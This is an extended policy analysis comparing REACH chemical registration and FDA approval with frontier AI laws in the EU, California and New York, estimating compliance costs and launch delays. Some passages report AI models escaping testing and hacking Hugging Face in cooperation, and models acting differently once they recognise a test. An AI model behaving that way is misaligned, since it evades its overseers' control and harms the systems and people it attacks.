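Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would also have fallen threefold without the new law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. Using several versions of this comparison, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

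This is better evidence than Peltzman's, and it suggests a smaller but still large effect. The estimate may be too low, because British firms also developed drugs for the American market and Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963. But the British figures include only two years before the American law, so an unusual year could distort the comparison.

The FDA argued that the fall was mostly in unimportant drugs. Peltzman's data from hospitals and medical panels don't support this, since they suggest fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective even before the law. But his calculation of the cost to patients left out drug safety, which was much of the reason Congress acted.

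### The first device of its kind

The average time the FDA took to approve a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) covers more than three decades of FDA approvals of high-risk medical devices. The first device of its type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the first competing product that followed it, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months.

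Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval was faster once the FDA had published guidelines on what an application should contain. A pioneer has to work out with the agency which trials and measurements will count as proof, and its competitors can then use the same ones.

According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on an earlier version of the research, Stern put the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market. Small companies made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the pioneering ones. The extra wait may deter firms with little money, although small firms may also avoid pioneering because the research itself is expensive. Stern measured delays for devices that reached the market, so her figures can't show how many devices firms never developed.

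Pioneers don't always wait longer for approval. Earlier studies of drugs found that the FDA approved early entrants faster than later ones, perhaps because the agency had decades of experience with drugs, which resemble one another more than devices do.

REACH's data-sharing rules pass part of the first firm's registration costs on to any firms that register later. Authorisation has no similar scheme, but ECHA publishes reference figures that any applicant can use, such as how much cancer risk rises with exposure to chromium.

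### Devices moved to lighter review

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval. Most Class II devices need FDA clearance, but the firm only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need little more than factory registration. The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class, and *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) used these moves to study approval.

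Rogers applied difference-in-differences to FDA records and patents, comparing each reclassified device type with similar types that stayed in their class and with types that moved later. The groups showed no sign of diverging beforehand. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315%, and the new patents received more citations. Entry by firms that had never applied before rose by 600%, from only about one such firm a decade for a typical device type to seven.

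Moving from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred comparison group. The price of medical procedures using these devices fell by 32% when a language model matched devices to procedures, and by about 13% when human coders did.

After the move to Class II, applications from the least experienced firms rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Requiring approval seems to favour companies that already know how to obtain it, and so to affect who innovates as well as how much.

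Some of the increase came from devices that firms had shelved or already sold in Europe, which partly explains why applications jumped immediately. Patents grew more gradually, as one would expect if firms were starting new research. The largest effects also come from only 12 device types, which the FDA had moved to lighter rules because it judged that those rules would control their risks.

Lighter review did not clearly make devices less safe. After moves to Class II, serious injuries showed no consistent change, though hospitalisations may have risen. After moves to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71%. Rogers attributes the fall to lawsuits, because firms could no longer cite FDA clearance as a defence in court. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose from a lawsuit than small firms that can go bankrupt.

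The results were less reassuring for newer technology. Rogers estimated that easing review by moving a device type to Class II improves safety only once the type is about 30 years old, and that moving it to Class I does so only at 63 years. The study covers established devices, so it gives no direct evidence about removing review for a product nobody has used before.

### Is it the permission or the data?

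The American approval rules also demand far more expensive evidence than a REACH registration.

| Rule | Who must agree before sale or use | Average cost to the firm | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | Nobody, if the dossier is complete | €69,000 per substance | About three weeks |
| REACH authorisation | European Commission | €200,000 per use | Ten months for opinions, then the decision |
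| US Class II device | FDA, usually on similarity to an existing device | $24 million | Ten-month delay to launch |
| US Class III device | FDA, on clinical evidence | $75 million | 21 months, or 28 for a pioneer |

(The two device costs come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms and cover all their FDA-related spending.)

A Class II clearance costs hundreds of times as much as a registration, so a filing rule that required the same evidence could discourage many devices even without approval. Neither the drug studies nor Rogers can separate the effect of requiring evidence from the effect of reviewing it, because the 1962 law and the device reclassifications changed both together. Stern's comparison of a pioneer device with its first competitor comes closest. Both go through the same kind of approval, and the pioneer waits longer largely because nobody has settled what it must prove.

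The evidence suggests that approval slows innovation more than filing does, and that the gap is widest when decisions have no time limit and firms don't know what the authority wants. The size of the gap is uncertain. Studies of REACH registration found no clear fall in research, while the FDA studies found large effects. Part of that contrast may reflect better data, because Rogers could compare devices that changed class with devices that did not, and researchers studying REACH have had no such comparison group.

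### What users gain from required trials

Approval can also increase innovation by making buyers trust new products, a possibility Peltzman raised in 1973. Patients and doctors would value an independent judgement of a new drug, but a private company would struggle to sell that judgement because people would soon hear the result without paying. A law that supplied the judgement could therefore raise demand by more than it raised costs.

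His data suggest that this did not happen for drugs overall. Grabowski and colleagues found that average yearly sales per new drug rose from $1.7 million for drugs launched in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those launched in 1967–71. Greater confidence could explain some of the increase, but so could growth in the drug market or firms dropping drugs with few buyers. Because the number of new drugs fell by two-thirds, their combined sales still fell by about 40%.

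The evidence of a benefit is stronger for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the EU, which let firms sell stents after relatively little testing, with the United States, which required larger trials. In their model, doctors are unsure how good a new stent is and learn from trials and experience. They estimated that without any testing, the risk would severely limit the use of new stents. They also estimated that the American requirements best balanced information against delay, and that the EU could have raised the total benefit to patients and producers by 20% by requiring more testing before sale.

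These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how doctors would behave without trials, behavior that nobody observed. Stents are also an extreme case, because a bad one can kill the patient and a doctor can't judge its quality by looking at it. The result is compatible with Rogers's finding that lighter review helped established devices, because doctors had used those devices for decades and learned little from another round of review.

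A filing rule offers less of this benefit, because no authority vouches for the data before the product goes on sale. Buyers can still use the published data, but they have to judge its quality themselves.

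## What must AI developers document before release, and what has it cost?

AI laws at the end of 2026 look more like REACH registration than FDA drug approval. The EU and California require developers of the most capable models to assess the dangers and document the results by release, but don't require permission to release them. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These rules are so new that there seems to be no causal study of their effect on research or release dates. The evidence on cost and delay is indirect, and much of it concerns other laws or voluntary decisions.

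### The EU: a report to the AI Office

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", for which the threshold is 10^25 operations (individual calculations) during training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that these rules apply to every developer above the threshold unless the European AI Office, which enforces them, grants a waiver. The office can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS.

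The act requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, but it gives little detail. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter, while Meta declined to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods meet the law, and may get more requests for information and for access to its models.

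A company that signs the Code of Practice first writes a framework that describes when it will test its models, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. It must then analyse the risks of the particular model, including its usefulness for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the company decides the risks are acceptable, it sends the AI Office a Model Report and can launch.

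The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test each new model, and it recommends giving them at least 20 business days. For a launch on 1 March 2027, they would need access from 1 February, and a company without a framework would have to confirm one by 15 February. Companies can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if they can't find qualified experts. CSIS reports that industry thought the provision on outside evaluators went beyond the act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

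Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British politicians, gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

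### California: publish by the day of release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above that level and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

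California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a short transparency report before or at release, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

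Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but each company chooses its own tests and danger thresholds. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Stopping outside testing after 20 days would violate a framework that promises 30 days, but probably not one that promises only "appropriate" testing.

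Nobody checks the report before the model goes on sale. The company posts it on its own website, where it can be part of a longer document such as a system card, the safety report that many developers already publish with a new model. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately receives summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one can't be fined under it for failing to publish its short report.

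*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply in 2026 when OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Judging by the law's text, this is probably because its release duties do not cover models a company is still testing, and most of its definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called its narrow scope a mistake.

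### New York and Illinois: registration and audits

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature first passed also let the attorney general seek a court order against the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Miller and colleagues. The amended act provides for fines instead.

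New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The law's thresholds and release reports match California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The New York State Senate's text also requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. If New York's regulator enforces this difference, vague promises may not satisfy the law.

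The act's registration rule requires no safety data, though it sounds as strict as REACH's "no data, no market". Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. It covers the company rather than each model, and the company renews it every two years or when the details change. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

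New York is still building the office that will run this system. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office made its first full-time hire only in September. Registration opened in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the attorney general set up an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

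Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, requires third-party evaluation. Lawmakers in California and New York considered the same requirement but removed it from the final versions of their bills, according to CSIS.

### Can any authority hold back a model?

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. The White House considered one after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme to give the government early access.

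CSIS also reports that on 12 June the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who were not US citizens. The government did not do this because of missing paperwork.

Congress might change this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give the government that power and override state AI laws. A House draft from June would override them for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). The administration also set up a task force, through an executive order in December 2025, to challenge state laws in court. The state laws had not been overridden or struck down by November, when New York began registering developers.

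| | EU AI Act, with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Due by release | Framework, risk assessment, usually outside testing, Model Report | Transparency report; framework and risk summaries if the developer is large | The same, plus registration of large developers |
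| Who receives it | AI Office | The public, on the company's website | The public; the state office gets the registration |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can an authority stop a release? | No approval needed, but recall is possible | No | No, once the company has registered |

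The EU rule is close to a filing rule, but nobody has to confirm that the Model Report is complete before launch, whereas ECHA does confirm that a registration dossier is complete. California's rule is lighter still, because the release report doesn't go to any authority.

### What compliance costs

No public estimate of AI developers' compliance costs is as detailed as the REACH surveys, and there is no good count of the staff involved. However, the laws show which costs to look for.

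The cost of a documentation law depends first on how much of the work a company would have done anyway. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A 2025 Oxford study cited by CSIS found that company frameworks largely matched the measures in the EU's Code. If a developer spends $5 million on testing and documents for a new model, and would have spent $4.5 million without the law, the law costs it $500,000. That cost could grow if competition gets tougher, because the law stops the company from dropping the work.

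Even the full cost would be small for the biggest companies. If 40 people worked on a release for three months, and each cost the company $500,000 a year, the total would be $5 million. That is 1% of yearly sales for a developer that has just crossed the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with sales of $20 billion.

Delay could cost much more. Suppose a new model adds 20% to sales, and outside testing postpones the launch by four weeks.

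| | Sales of $500 million | Sales of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and documents | $5 million | $5 million |
| Sales lost in a four-week delay | $7.7 million | $308 million |
| Maximum fine in California | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

The lost profit is smaller than the lost sales, since running a model is expensive. Even so, a large company that cared only about money would release its model on time and pay the Californian fine rather than wait four weeks. Fines that small can't be why big developers comply, and those that do probably care more about their reputation, their customers or later lawsuits. The EU's fines are large enough to change that decision.

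Testing delays a launch only if it takes longer than the company's remaining work. If a company gives evaluators a nearly finished model while its staff spend five more weeks on safety training, 20 business days of testing cause no delay. If the remaining work takes two weeks, the same testing delays the launch by two weeks. Evaluators who test an unfinished version may miss the effects of later changes, so the schedule with the least delay is not the most informative one.

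Companies' political positions are weak evidence about cost. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests OpenAI doesn't find the current duties very expensive. But it was under pressure at the time, and a large company can benefit from rules that cost its smaller rivals proportionally more.

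### Late launches in Europe

Companies have launched several AI products late in the EU, but the best-known cases had little to do with the AI Act.

- **ChatGPT in Italy.** In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service there and restored it about four weeks later.
- **Google's Bard.** Google postponed its EU launch in June 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not seen the data protection impact assessment. The chatbot launched about a month later.
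- **Meta AI.** Meta put its European plans on hold in June 2024, when the Irish regulator objected to training on users' public posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025.
- **Apple Intelligence.** Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back these features because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

Three of these delays concerned privacy law and the fourth concerned competition law. All four began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so those duties could have contributed only if companies were preparing for them early.

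The Bard case is the closest to a duty to supply safety data, because the regulator was waiting for a document. It suggests that such a duty can delay a launch by weeks. However, the regulator wanted to know how Google handled personal data, not how dangerous the model was. Some of the stated reasons for delays also come from companies that were arguing with the EU about the same laws. Apple, for example, had an interest in blaming the Digital Markets Act. New products also often reach some countries later because of translation or limited computing capacity.

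A gap between American and European launch dates therefore can't measure the effect of AI safety rules, even for recent models. If privacy reviews delay a model's European launch by six weeks, and the company prepares its Model Report during that time, the AI Act has added nothing to the delay.

### Testing and delays that companies chose

Developers also let outsiders test their models, although they have no legal duty to do so. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many models on the same voluntary basis, but Miller and colleagues point out that companies can refuse testing and reject its findings. Google DeepMind did not give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in 2025.

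In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators a more permanent role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Those evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

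These voluntary arrangements go further than California's law, which only requires a company to disclose how far outsiders were involved, so a company could comply by reporting that none were. But a company can end an arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and it chooses which evaluators get access.

The longest announced delay is also voluntary, not the result of a documentation duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which Anthropic wants to use to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

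The six-week delay is useful evidence of how much delaying one part of the work slows the whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The estimate comes from a model rather than observation, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training starts.

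The estimate doesn't transfer directly to a law that delays releases, because the developer loses sales but its researchers can keep using the unreleased model and work on the next one. Research would suffer mainly if the company needed the income to fund it, or if its researchers had to do the testing. A company can lose customers to a rival during a four-week wait and still make as much technical progress. A study that measured only release dates would therefore exaggerate how much the rules slowed innovation.

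### How good are the published documents?

Most ratings of AI companies' safety work date from before SB 53 took effect, and they were low. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker on promises they made at a 2024 summit. Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

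Both groups campaign for safer AI and chose their own criteria, so the grades partly reflect what they think companies should do. A low grade can also mean that a company ran the tests but kept the results private. However, the California legislature also concluded that not all developers were reporting consistently and in enough detail, and gave this as a reason for the law.

Companies have also published documents late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety document, about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report no later than release for models above the computing threshold. This deadline is the easiest part of the law to check, because anyone can compare the release date with the publication date.

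Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a document is accurate. In November 2026 METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to internal data that ordinary readers lack. It wrote in its assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

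SB 53 allows similar redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. A developer can therefore comply with the law and still publish a report that outsiders can't verify.

Nobody seems to have compared the documents published before and after January 2026 in a way that shows whether the law improved them. Such a comparison would be difficult because the companies were also responding to the hack, to customers and to the new evaluators in their offices.

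## Does the chemical evidence carry over to frontier AI models?

Few people seem to have compared REACH with AI rules directly. One exception is the blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, a thought experiment in which companies would register AI systems for uses such as facial recognition, test them by agreed methods and share the costs. The post suggests that this approach would suit systems with similar data requirements, and that there might be few of those. Frontier models also differ from chemicals in other ways, some of which make harm to innovation less likely than under REACH and others more likely.

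### What a dossier costs next to a model

A registration dossier is expensive relative to the sales of a small chemical product. A surfactant that sells 100 tonnes a year brings in 70,000 to 120,000 euros, and the average dossier costs 69,000 euros, more than half of a year's sales.

Paperwork for a frontier model is a much smaller burden. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what a strict draft of the act would have cost developers. The nonprofit assumed that a company would need five more people for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. The company would also pay outside evaluators and write documentation.

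| Operations in training | Investment per model | Cost of complying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the investment by about 33 but raises the cost of complying by only 72%, so that cost is nearly fixed, as it is for a chemical.

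The shares depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, included the cost of chips that a company can reuse for later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million, which would raise that model's share from 0.22% to about 2.5%, treating a euro as a dollar. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. The 1.41 million euros would be 1.4% of that, and a more generous $5 million for testing and documents would be 5%.

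Even the generous figure of $5 million per model is small for a leading developer. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If it released ten models in that time and spent that much on each, the total would be about 0.6% of its computing and infrastructure spending.

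The Future Society assumed a wage bill of 41 million euros at every size, so even the smallest developer in the table is not really small. A company with a wage bill of 5 million would invest about 24 million in a model trained with 10^24 operations, and compliance would cost 3.4% of that. Such a company is well below the thresholds for the EU's strictest rules and the American state laws.

Other estimates are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to 400,000 euros for some types of system. These figures come from different studies, but they are compatible with compliance being a small share of the expense of a frontier model, since 400,000 euros is 17% of a 2.4-million-euro project and 0.02% of a 2-billion-euro one.

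Forecasts of compliance costs may also be too low in general. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, an essay on privacy and reporting rules, reports that three chatbots, prompted to act as compliance officers, gave much higher cost estimates than official sources did. This is weak evidence, but the forecasters of REACH did underestimate the cost of dossiers and coordination by more than half. If The Future Society's cost estimates were ten times too low, compliance would cost about 0.7% of the investment at 10^26 operations and more than 10% at 10^24.

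The direct cost should therefore drive out fewer AI developers than REACH drove out sellers of chemicals.

### Few developers, many customers

The AI laws cover perhaps a dozen or two companies, whereas more than 5,400 filed chemical registrations for the 2018 deadline alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither the Californian nor the New York law is aimed at small developers. *SB 53 FAQs*, which seems to describe an earlier text of the Californian bill, says a training run at the bill's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage startup.

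REACH most clearly hurt small sellers of low-volume products, and AI laws currently cover hardly any comparable firms. This may change as computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million after four years, and more companies could afford to train models that the laws cover.

Many firms resemble REACH's downstream users because they build products on another company's AI model. Some downstream users lost a chemical when its supplier withdrew it. If an AI supplier stays out of Europe, its customers have only a few other leading developers to turn to, but they can switch by changing some software, which is easier than reformulating a paint.

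### A six-month delay

Delay matters much more for AI than for chemicals. If a dye earns a steady profit until a fixed date ten years away, launching six months late costs 5% of the total. A leading AI model may not stay in front for six months. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had twice the previous leader's estimate for the longest software tasks a model can complete. That previous leader was only two months old. If a model earns most of its profit in the six months before a better one replaces it, a four-week delay costs about 15% of the profit and a six-month delay costs nearly all of it.

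Progress has also accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a company that loses six months of progress falls as far behind as it would have in a year at the earlier rate. The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so six months could equal about 8 to 18 months at the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

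But the delays from a wait before each release would add up only if work on the next model had to stop during the wait. Suppose a company releases models in January, May and September, and a new law adds four weeks to each launch. If its researchers keep working during the wait, the models come out in February, June and October, and each still sells for four months before the next one replaces it. The company is permanently a month late, but its models improve as fast as before.

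If every company has to wait four weeks, none loses its lead, but an exempt rival can be ahead for four weeks of each four-month cycle. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market, so rivals there face the same duties. A company that voluntarily gives evaluators more time could still fall behind rivals that don't.

Firms reported delays under REACH that averaged a little over three months, and most chemical companies survived them. This doesn't show that a three-month delay in releasing an AI model would do little harm. Current AI laws don't require such a delay, though, and the EU Code's recommended 20 business days of outside testing can overlap with the company's remaining work.

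### Tests that go out of date

Chemical laboratories follow test guidelines that governments have agreed through the OECD, so a 28-day rat study is done in much the same way in Osaka as in Hamburg. AI evaluations are much less standardised. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that letting an AI agent use more computation during a test changes its measured ability and how fast frontier AI appears to be advancing. Two companies could therefore test the same model honestly and report different results.

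Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR judged that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some AI models can also recognise that they are in a test and may act differently outside it, a problem that toxicity studies on rats don't have.

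Better tests will cost more. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human programmer needs to do it. The hardest tasks GPT-3.5 could do took a programmer about 30 seconds, and the hardest Opus 4.6 could do took 12 hours. Suppose testers pay three programmers $100 an hour to attempt each of 100 tasks. This costs $250 at 30 seconds a task and $360,000 at 12 hours. The Future Society could therefore be underestimating costs when it assumes that testing grows by only a third for each tenfold increase in computation.

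For now, the lack of standard tests probably makes compliance cheaper, because companies can choose their own tests. It also makes the filed data less useful, which weakens the main reason for requiring them. Innovation would suffer if an authority began to demand particular evidence before deciding what it wanted. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that such uncertainty makes pioneers wait longer for approval.

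### Sharing the bill

Firms that register the same chemical can file one set of tests because the substance is the same whoever makes it. Two companies' models differ, so a test of one is little evidence about the other. AI developers therefore mostly can't use REACH's main way of cutting costs. However, about half of the substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes had a single registrant, who couldn't split the cost either.

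Developers could share the tests. If a good set of tests for whether a model would help someone make biological weapons cost $3 million to build, five developers could pay $600,000 each and run the tests on their own models. They would need a neutral body to keep some of the questions secret, because a model trained on the answers would get a misleading score.

Some parallels are closer. Companies that adapt the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) could share the evaluation of the original. The EU Code exempts a model from outside testing if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This resembles read-across in chemistry and carries the same risk that companies will overstate the similarity.

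Competing developers also guard information other than test results. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI put itself at a real disadvantage by publishing its internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests giving sensitive details only to governments or other trusted bodies, and notes that direct exchanges between competitors could raise competition law problems.

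### Harm before release

A new molecule can do little harm to the public while it stays in the lab, so lawmakers could exempt research from REACH without giving up much safety. But an AI model can cause harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and METR later investigated how they had behaved and worked together. Developers also use stronger models internally than any they sell, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

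Rules tied to release miss most of this. In 2024, California's lawmakers passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down before they began training it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law they later adopted applies at the deployment stage. The law's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are an exception.

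Requiring developers to file safety documents before training, rather than at release, could cover more of the danger, but it would affect research directly, which REACH was designed to avoid. Suppose one in five large training runs leads to a product, and the documents cost $1 million per run. Filing at release would cost $1 million per product, and filing before training would cost $5 million. The REACH studies found little harm to research under a rule that exempted most research, so they can't show that requiring documents before training would also do little harm.

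Belfield proposes a limited version in which companies would report the expected dates, computation and capabilities of a frontier training run, their security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. He argues that this would cost a small fraction of what the run costs, because companies already have the information. Evaluators could use the notice to prepare, which might shorten the wait at the end.

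Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A registration dossier contains nothing similar, since a chemical does not help to design the next one.

### Tonnes and operations

Lawmakers used tonnage as a rough proxy for how many people a chemical would reach, and they use training computation as a proxy for what a model can do, and so for how dangerous it could be. Neither measures harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that computation thresholds could catch harmless systems and miss smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. EU lawmakers dealt with a similar problem in REACH by setting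 lower tonnage thresholds for known carcinogens when they fixed the first deadlines.

A chemical firm has to sell less to stay in a lower tonnage band, but an AI developer can stay below a computation threshold by finding a more efficient way to train an equally capable model. If training efficiency tripled in a year, a model that needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations would need only 5 × 10^25 the next year, and the Californian rules would no longer cover it.

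There is evidence that this is already happening. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training, so extra computation there can't explain the models' abilities. A reply to that post points out that training the strongest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

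On these figures, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without the report that California requires, though it publishes system cards anyway. More of them probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but Anthropic has not published how many fall below it.

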